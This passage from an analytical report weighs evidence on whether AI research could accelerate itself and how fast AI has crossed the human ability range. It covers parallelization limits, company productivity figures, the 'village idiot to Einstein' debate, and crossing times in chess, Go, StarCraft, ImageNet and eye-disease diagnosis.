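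Forethought nevertheless argues that these findings could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. They make it less likely if past progress is a guide, because software would have improved only about half as fast from 2017 to 2025 if compute had stayed fixed at a low level. They could make it more likely because compute will probably have grown a great deal by the time AI systems can take over the research. Researchers might then find many improvements that nobody could have noticed in smaller training runs, and work through them without more chips. This argument for an explosion is harder to test because it concerns undiscovered methods.

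### Limits to working in parallel

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that a large enough increase in researchers can speed up progress by any amount. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one set of changes before they can plan the next.

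Trammell sees two limits of this kind in AI research. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can't shorten each run indefinitely. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code immediately. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. For example, Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

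The outcome then depends on how quickly the methods for organising research improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the usual forecast is unchanged. If they fall somewhat behind, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising indefinitely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

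Eth and Davidson had considered one of these limits, the months it takes to train a leading model. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They think training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

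### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own models help them, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers each added, on average, about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

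These figures show that the companies use AI much more than before, but they are weak evidence of how much research has sped up. Lines of code measure volume, and OpenAI's figure measures an input. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, but a 2025 study that measured engineers' productivity found that AI reduced it.

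An outside measurement by Epoch AI suggests a real but smaller change. Epoch examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors added a piece of code representing very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this help is enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. If r is 1, research output has to double every time software efficiency doubles. By their estimate, doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

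Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI barely helped engineers. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

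That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, rather than threefold, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough. But if productivity really only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point, which is still too low. The calculation also uses one average for the whole period, though the benefit from each additional point has probably been rising.

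Tadepalli's paper, from late October 2026, separates two things that the other models combine: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If the share grows too slowly, progress has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if efficiency does, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

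Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running a model at a given level of performance, which fits the question better than training efficiency does. He compares this with the growth of staff at AI companies and gets returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For the share of tasks, he combines the growth in METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses and gets returns of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

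Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect how much the published estimates differ. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, so it can't show whether either need would stop the acceleration.

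## Is the difference between a mediocre and an outstanding human small?

How long AI takes to go from mediocre to outstanding human performance depends on the size of the gap between them, as well as on how fast AI improves. According to one influential argument, the gap is tiny, so AI will cross it almost at once.

The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he describes two charts of intelligence that he draws in lectures. The first is a line with "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second is a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. Yudkowsky thinks people who discuss AI should use the longer line.

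### The argument from similar brains

The argument has three steps:

1. Human brains are nearly alike. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences.
2. The distance between those two people is therefore tiny compared with the distance from a mouse or a chimpanzee to any human.
3. An AI that has climbed as far as the village idiot will therefore soon pass Einstein.

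Yudkowsky's essay covers only the first two steps. The third appears in another passage of his, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky imagines AI gradually passing mice and chimpanzees while people still consider it "dumb" because it can't speak fluently or write scientific papers, and then going from below the village idiot to above Einstein in a month or so.

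In the caption to his own version of the chart, Bostrom writes that getting AI to the village idiot's level will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than getting it from there to well above any human. He is more cautious in the main text, where he writes only that a human-centred view may lead people to underestimate progress below the human level, and that the difficulty of improving a human-level AI is hard to predict.

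The third step also assumes that AI covers equal distances on this scale in roughly equal times. Suppose AI takes 50 years to reach the village idiot, and the human range is 1% as long as the distance already covered. AI would then cross the human range in six months at a steady pace, but in 25 years if each step within it took 50 times as long. We can't infer which pace to expect from the similarity of human brains.

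People overlook progress in systems they consider stupid. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that this explains how people could mistake easy progress for difficult progress, but doesn't explain why progress would be easy.

Measuring distance by shared brain parts is also a problem because it makes even the distance from mouse to Einstein tiny. When Yudkowsky's essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, one reader noted in support that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But this undermines the argument, because the human range is then no longer short compared with the range below it. And if small differences in design can separate a mouse's abilities from a person's, they might also create a large gap between two people's abilities.

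The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky took this as a failure to imagine minds far beyond Einstein's. But they could both have been right, since Hofstadter may have been thinking of what people can do, while Yudkowsky was comparing how their brains are built.

Bostrom gives other reasons why the crossing could be fast. One missing insight might hold AI back until everything else is in place, so that AI advances quickly once someone finds it. A new human-level AI might also improve quickly by reading the whole internet or running on many more computers. Members of the reading group replied that developers would probably have already used those resources to reach human level. The history of language models supports this reply so far, since developers trained them on huge collections of web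 pages long before the models could do expert work.

### Room above the human range

The long line to the right of Einstein represents a separate claim, that minds far more capable than any human are possible. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, takes this to be the chart's point and says the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

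There could be room above human ability even if AI needed a century to cross the human range. Chess programs took decades to cross it and then kept improving. The evidence for room above us also differs from the evidence that the human range is small. To argue that there is room above us, Yudkowsky points to how badly evolution equipped the brain for abstract work. The brain has trillions of synapses, yet most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

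The range of human ability could also be small without AI being able to go far beyond it. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that problems might grow in complexity so quickly that people and machines reach the same limit. Computers might then become as smart as people and have faster access to knowledge, but not become much smarter.

### Grace's rocket cars

Katja Grace accepts that human brains are very similar and expects AI to go far beyond human abilities, but she does not think it follows that AI will move quickly from mediocre to expert human performance. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) argues that the smartest people's brains may have the same design as everyone else's, with less wrong with them.

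She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour, while others barely move because they have broken parts. You are building your own car, which is not quite as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Since the cars are so alike, you expect yours to reach a few hundred miles per hour soon after it reaches two. But mending a rocket car's fuel tank might take an afternoon, while getting from the first car that can do two miles per hour to a working rocket car might take two centuries.

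In people, the broken parts would be harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. Suppose each person is born with one new harmful mutation, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones per generation. The average then settles at 100 per person, where gains and losses balance. By chance, some people will carry 80 and others 120, so their abilities will differ. We would see such differences whether designing a better brain was easy or nearly impossible, because the calculation doesn't depend on that.

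The example shows that even if two machines are almost identical, we can infer little from that about how long either takes to build. It doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. Grace also notes that her objection could fail if the harm from a typical mutation is related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

Grace's other example is less convincing. She says a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead humans long ago without then quickly surpassing living ones. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal. That is true, but the example then depends on how important the differences between living people's brains are, which is the point in dispute.

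The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought it would be strange for AI developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Something like this did happen with language models, though. Before 2022, developers divided compute badly between model size and training text, and correcting this produced a large gain without a new design. Developers also train the same design at several sizes, and the larger versions usually do better. Some AI progress therefore comes from fixing how a design is trained or making the model larger, rather than from inventing a new design, though larger models take a lot of compute.

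It is also unclear how much of human variation comes from broken parts. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically*, argues that a general fault, such as less efficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. That fits the correlation between scores on different mental tests, but not people's very specific talents. He doubts that damage to a single brain region explains those talents either, because a skill such as drawing probably doesn't depend on one region. These are hunches rather than measurements, and they cast more doubt on broken parts as an explanation of special talents than of general ability.

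### How widely people differ

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues from differences in performance that the human range is wide. It cites the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, and William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. By contrast, the psychologist David Wechsler found in 1935 that, on abilities with a true zero, the best of every thousand people were often only two or three times as good as the worst.

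| What is compared | Difference | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least productive researchers in a laboratory | at least 10-fold | output |
| Programmers | about 10-fold, though disputed | output |
| Entrants in one Putnam competition | a third scored 0, one scored 100 | points |
| Fastest and mediocre runners, 100 metres | 2-fold | speed |
| Fastest and mediocre runners, one mile | 4-fold | speed |
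| Best and worst of a thousand people (Wechsler) | often 2- to 3-fold | various scales with a true zero |
| Novice and best-ever chess player | 800 and 2882 | Elo rating |

The Putnam problems are so hard that a third of the entrants score zero, but this doesn't make the winner infinitely better at mathematics than they are. An easier exam would show differences among the weaker entrants. Elo ratings have no true zero, so a player rated 2400 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1200. The figures for research and programming leave out everyone who never entered those fields, which probably makes the human range look narrower than it is. These figures reflect motivation and training as well as ability.

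Even with Wechsler's figure, whether the human range is small compared with everything below it depends on the scale. Suppose the worst of a thousand people scores 1 and the best scores 2.5. The human range covers 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point between zero and the worst person. If we count doublings instead, the human range is only 1.3 doublings, while a machine that starts at a thousandth of the worst person's score needs ten doublings to reach it.

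AI Impacts says it would most like to measure a level of ability by how hard it is to build a machine that has it. Output, speed and exam points don't measure that. The fact that most people could never have discovered general relativity doesn't show that the range of human ability is wide, either. We chose that example because it is near the limit of human ability, so it would be beyond most people however narrow the range was.

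A calculation in Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, comes closer, because it relates ability to the amount of hardware. Grace estimates what doubling the size of a brain would do for a chess player:

- Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
- The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about 1/3, so 7 standard deviations of size go with about 2 of intelligence.
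- If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess, 2 standard deviations of intelligence give 1 of chess ability, or about 300 Elo points.

Chess programs, by contrast, gained only 30–60 points per doubling of hardware. At that rate, going from 800 to 2882 would take 35 to 70 doublings, compared with about 7 at 300 points each. Grace suggests that an AI based on an understanding of human intelligence might therefore cross the range faster than chess programs did, if hardware matters enough compared with software.

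The calculation is very rough, as she says. Nobody has a brain 7 standard deviations larger than average, and the correlation doesn't show that a bigger brain causes the extra intelligence. If "half of the variation" means half of the variance, as it usually does in statistics, the last step gives about 420 points instead of 300. The gain for chess programs also varies, and at the slowest setting in Hippke's Stockfish tests it was about as large as Grace's estimate for brains. So the difference between brains and programs may be partly due to where the programs were on the curve.

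### Alexander's explanations

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read AI Impacts' evidence that programs took decades to cross the human range in several games. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tries to explain how both could be right.

He first considers harmful mutations, which he thinks can explain why people differ but don't resolve the original puzzle. A mouse still seems immeasurably further from an average person than that person is from Einstein, so he would expect a machine to spend far longer below the human range than inside it.

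Alexander next considers whether people use their brains very inefficiently for tasks such as chess. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations per second. The brain may be similar. It does complicated calculations to catch a ball, but most people struggle to multiply two-digit numbers. A poor chess player may be using a tiny part of the brain's power, and a master much more of it. The range of human chess ability would then be wide even if people's brains were equally powerful.

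Driving seems to be a counterexample. It relies on recognising objects and moving around them, which the brain evolved to do. Yet it seemed to Alexander in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

That could be because a task combines many abilities. A self-driving car might have far better reflexes than any person but be far worse at dealing with ice or an animal on the road, making it a middling driver overall. Alexander finds it surprising that such averages would land within the human range so often. A good answer from one of his readers is that people only compare humans with computers on tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

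Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, harmful mutations can spread people over a wide range while leaving them all well above chimpanzees. If AI takes five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee's 20 and continues at that rate, it would need another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and 37.5 more to reach Einstein.

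Alexander tries to support this with the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees are 2 points above mice and humans are 5 points above chimpanzees, but as ratios the gaps are fivefold and threefold, so here too which gap is larger depends on the scale. He also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. The smallest of these brains was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because if brain size and intelligence have a correlation of 1/3, as Grace assumes, size accounts for only about a ninth of the variation between people.

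AI might cross the range of human ability quickly even if that range is wide. Evolution produced human brains in a short time, so Alexander infers that intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. In 2017 he saw no sign of this in AI, where each better chess program took a lot of work. Language models have since improved partly by growing larger, but each further gain of the same size in their capability scores requires multiplying compute again, so the analogy makes scaling sound easier than it is.

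### Practice or general ability?

In all of his explanations, Alexander accepts that the range of ability in chess is evidence about the range of human brains. Matthew Barnett questions this in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). He writes that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat him easily, but that Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, while Barnett has hardly played. A fairer test would compare Carlsen with people who had practised as much. Barnett therefore separates competence, meaning how well someone performs a task now, from the ability to learn it.

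Barnett suggests that people with equal background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and that most people could learn what the best can if they really tried, whereas a mouse could never learn chess. He uses Grace's explanation of broken parts to account for the differences in learning ability that do exist. He later made a weaker claim, that people differ less in how fast they learn than in how well they perform. One reader thought the opposite was true of plumbers, because expert plumbers are all about equally good but the bright ones became experts sooner.

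A reader of Grace's post on chess made a similar objection with an example from machine learning. Giving a language model trained on general text extra training on British history might improve its answers on that subject as much as 20 years of general AI progress would. The reader argued that we should hold this special training constant when measuring how wide the human range of general ability is.

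One experiment from the 1960s counted how many trials different learners needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760 and the best human learners 138. The gap between the children and the best learners was 622 trials, slightly more than the 550 between chimpanzees and the children. Those results don't fit a very narrow human range, although much of the gap among humans may be due to age. This is also a single experiment on a simple task.

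Psychologists also disagree about how much practice explains. *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the work of David Hambrick and Elizabeth Meinz. They accept that practice is important but argue that general, partly inherited capacities also affect skilled performance, especially working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The essay *There are only four skills* goes further and attributes most differences in performance to general intelligence, and then conscientiousness, rather than expertise. It is based on watching the staff behind the website LessWrong learn new jobs, so it is an impression from one small organisation, which presumably selects its staff carefully.

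Practice and ability are also hard to separate because each can lead to more of the other. In *To what extent is exceptional ability heritable?*, Matuschak describes how a child with a slight inherited advantage may do better at first, practise more as a result and end up far ahead. Most of the final gap then comes from practice, although a small difference in ability started it.

If practice explains most of the range in human skill at games, slow progress in chess is weaker evidence that AI will take decades to go from mediocre to outstanding in general ability. That doesn't mean AI will soon do expert work, because a system with an average person's ability to learn would still have to acquire the expertise. AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to match the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000. It was about 2,000 times less efficient at learning from games, but a computer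 can play against itself far faster than a person can play. Other kinds of expertise, such as running a long laboratory experiment, can't be practised this quickly.

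## How long did AI take to go from beginner to champion in games and image recognition?

We can't infer how fast AI will cross the human range from the similarity of human brains, so it helps to look at tasks where machines have already crossed it. AI Impacts has dated the crossing for six tasks, four of them games. The last column stops in 2020, when AI Impacts published most of these studies.

| Task | Low level | Passed | High level | Passed | Crossing time | Further progress |
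|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, rated 800 | 1957 | Best human rating, 2882 | 2006 | 49 years | at least 14 years |
| Go | Beginner | before 1987 | Top-ranked player | 2017 | over 30 years | at least 3 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner | about 1956 | World champion | 1994 | about 38 years | 13 years, to perfect play |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | New player | 1998 | Strong professional | 2018 | about 20 years | at least 2 years |
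| ImageNet photographs | Median of five untrained people | 2012 | One trained annotator | 2015 | 3 years | at least 5 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | Just below expert | 1996 | Expert | 2016 | 20 years | not given |

AI Impacts gives about 21 years for StarCraft and about ten for diabetic retinopathy, but the dates it lists for each are 20 years apart. Many of the other dates are also less certain than they look.

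### Chess

Chess has the clearest scale, but its early records are poor. The 1957 date comes from an unsourced chart, and AI Impacts found another chart that shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The earlier date is doubtful, because the first complete chess program seems to have been Bernstein's, from about 1957. If the 1957 rating is right, programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play a full game.

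In 2006 Rybka was rated 2902, higher than Kasparov's 2851, the best human rating at the time, and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Machine ratings rose by an average of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the best program on the Swedish list had 3558. The rate of progress therefore didn't change much around the level of the best humans. The small difference between the two rates means little, since a rating earned against other computers may not equal the same rating earned against people.

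AI Impacts doesn't end the count with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, because a six-game match is too short to show which player is stronger. If half the games are draws, a player rated 50 points lower than their opponent would still win about one six-game match in five.

Steady progress can look sudden to anyone who follows only match results, which in chess would have shown decades of human wins and then a fairly quick change. According to *step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on an essay, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and grandmasters went from winning nine games in ten to losing nine in ten within a decade. The Elo formula gives a slightly slower reversal. At 50 points a year, a player's expected score would fall from 81% to 19% in ten years, and a fall from 90% to 10% would take about 15.

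### Go

A beginner in Go starts at the rank of 30 kyu, works down to 1 kyu, and then climbs through the amateur dan ranks from 1 to 7. Professionals have their own dan ranks, up to 9.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and thinks programs passed human beginners some time before 1987. She can't be more precise because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. For those years, she relies on informed guesses from a Go wiki and David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program.

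Better evidence comes from computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which covers games between programs and people from 1989 onward. In many of these games, the program had a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each played the leading program, Handtalk, with an 11-stone handicap for the program. One trainee won and two lost. The site treats the trainees as amateur 6 dan and counts each stone as one rank, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of a middling amateur.

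By the same conversion, the best professionals were 14 ranks above Handtalk. Grace's 2013 survey found that Go programs gained about one stone a year, and at that rate programs would have caught up with the professionals in about 2011. AlphaGo came later than that, but the 14-rank estimate is based on three games with large handicaps and could easily be off by several ranks. Progress also depended on whether programs could use better hardware. From about 2000 until Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, faster processors barely helped Go programs.

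In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal ones. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016, five months after the games with Fan, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

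Grace ends her count in 2017, again because winning a match doesn't prove greater strength. In October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke, which is a lead of about 360 Elo points. So the new version was stronger than Ke unless the older one was more than 360 points weaker than him, which is unlikely given that it beat him. This assumes that a lead over another program carries over to human opponents.

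Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that Go programs took twenty years to go from worse than children to better than anyone, but only about six months to go from never having beaten a professional to being champion. Chess programs crossed the top of the human range much more slowly. Professional level starts at a rating of 2200, according to a source that AI Impacts cites. If that is right, chess programs took about 16 years to get from there to Rybka's rating, gaining 43 points a year.

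People who expect AI to go quickly from mediocre to outstanding can point to those last months. After decades of gradual progress, one project took Go programs from strong amateur play past every professional in about two years. On a chart from DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo's maker, the earlier program Crazy Stone has an Elo rating of about 1900, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan about 3100, the one that beat Lee 3700, and the one that beat Ke 4800. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, reached 5185, which *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best humans. Games between programs may exaggerate these gaps, as they seemed to when Stockfish played its own older versions.

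In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, Brundage argues that the jump looks smaller after allowing for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of human games. Against Fan it ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, while Crazy Stone used fewer than 48 ordinary processors and no graphics processors.

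With only one graphics processor, AlphaGo had a rating of about 2200, some 300 points above Crazy Stone's. More hardware therefore accounted for roughly 900 of the 1,200 points between Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan. But the share credited to hardware again depends on which change is counted first, because AlphaGo's neural networks were written to use graphics processors and Crazy Stone wasn't.

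Brundage also doubts that the result was ten years early. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who worked on poker programs, told Brundage that it would take at most five years. The longer forecasts came from individual experts, and Brundage knew of no rigorous survey. However, progress had slowed after Yamashita's forecast, so someone who repeated his calculation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

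None of this makes sudden jumps unlikely in future. Brundage noticed that more hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level, and he suggests that human skill may span a fairly small part of the possible range. He thinks that if DeepMind had begun 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, its program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. So a well-funded project can cross much of the human range quickly if nobody has yet used the available hardware on the task.

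Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports a much shorter time. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and, after 36 hours of training, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. But those 36 hours cover only one program's training, while the full time AI took to go from beginner to champion also includes the decades people spent finding a method that worked.

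### Draughts, StarCraft and poker

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found several contradictions. It starts counting from about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television. AI Impacts cites the rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw the program as part of the evidence that it played at beginner level. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called a former Connecticut champion, although he first won that title four years later.

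The end date for draughts depends on one player, Marion Tinsley. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with him, then became champion when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Tinsley was far better than his closest rival, so the time AI took to cross the human range might have been shorter if AI Impacts had used the second-best player as the top of that range.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses 1998 as the date AI could reach beginner level, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought it had been possible from the beginning to write a program that could beat a new player. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's standings, so the win doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best players. The two dates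 also come from different games, since the 1998 date is for the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. This version did better than 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. The best professionals are presumably in the other 0.2%, so it isn't clear that AlphaStar had passed them under these rules.

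*AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and counts 18 years from the better-than-average program Loki in 1997 to Cepheus in 2015. Cepheus was practically unbeatable, which is a higher standard than beating the best people. A 2007 program, Polaris, had already beaten a team of six professionals, though it lost narrowly to two others. The time from Loki to Polaris is ten years. In the no-limit version of the game, Claudico finished slightly behind professionals in 2015, and its successor Libratus beat four of them by a wide margin in 2017.

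The study's other crossing times are less useful. It gives 14 years for summarising text, from 2005 to 2019, but the first program picked out existing sentences and the last one wrote new ones. It gives seven years for making pictures, ending in 2021 with OpenAI's DALL-E. The study calls DALL-E superhuman but has no scale for comparing pictures, and DALL-E needed a person to tell it what to draw. It gives no crossing time for manual dexterity, because robots were still far behind people.

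### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and was marked correct if any of them matched the label. The error rates in the table come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Error |
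|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

AI Impacts set the low end of human performance by testing five untrained people, who were its own researchers and a few friends. They had no time limit and continued for as long as they had patience. Their median error rate was 19%.

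The trained annotator who set the high end practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more, at about one a minute. Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the annotator's 5.1%. That difference is too small to mean much, because a sample of 1,500 gives a margin of error of about one percentage point. Microsoft's ResNet clearly beat the annotator later that year, and AI Impacts uses that result as the end of the crossing.

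The contest's organisers also tested a second annotator, who practised on only 100 photographs and had an error rate of 12.0%. This person is a reasonable stand-in for a trained amateur. Clarifai was the first winner to do better, in 2013, so if the second annotator marks the low end of human performance, the crossing took two years instead of three. But this annotator labelled only 258 photographs, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 16%. The crossing could therefore have started in 2012, 2013 or 2014, and taken one to three years.

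A similar change to the chess benchmark shortens the time to champion level by about the same proportion. If programs gained 43 points a year throughout, they reached an average player's rating of 1500 in about 1973 and took another 33 years to reach champion level, compared with 49 years from beginner level. Counting from the start of the Swedish list gave 22 years. Chess took far longer than ImageNet by any of these figures.

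The top of the human range on ImageNet is also debatable. Both annotators labelled 204 of the photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these. The first contest winner with an error rate that low was SENet in 2017, which would make the crossing five years from AlexNet. However, this sample was easier than the full test, since GoogLeNet's error was 4.9% on the sample and 6.7% on the full test. AI Impacts uses the first annotator's 5.1% error as the top of the human range, while *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats it as average human performance. It puts beginners at about twice that error and superhuman performance at half of it, which gives four years, from 2013 to 2017.

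The test also favours machines in some ways. It includes more than 120 breeds of dog, and confusing such similar categories caused 37% of the first annotator's errors. Another 24% came from not realising that a category existed. GoogLeNet failed more often on small or thin objects and on photographs with colour filters, which people handled easily. The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

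### Diabetic retinopathy

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with doctors on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they identify as healthy).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 eye doctors | 82% | 95% |
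| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The first program was already better than the doctors at finding disease, but it raised more false alarms. Google's program still raised false alarms slightly more often than the average doctor, so the date when programs reached expert level depends on how much false alarms matter compared with missed cases. The figures also come from different sets of photographs. Nobody tested untrained people, so the 20 years cover only the upper part of the range of human skill.

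Later tests suggest that Google's result did not apply to programs in general. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that seven programs tested on photographs from 23,724 American veterans had sensitivities from 51% to 86%, and that most did no better than human graders.

### Why these tasks?

Researchers studied tasks that people already competed at or that somebody had built a test for, because they could measure crossing times for those tasks. A commenter on Grace's 2015 post about chess suggested that people may choose competitive games because practice makes a large difference to how well they play. If so, games have a wider human range than most tasks, and their crossing times are unusually long.

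Grace acknowledged that AI had sometimes gone from below to above human level in years instead of decades, but thought the clearest cases were narrow or easy, such as arithmetic and simple board games. Backgammon took about two decades, while Atari video games took much less time. Brundage found that Atari programs were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and that by early 2016 their average score was about six times the human score.

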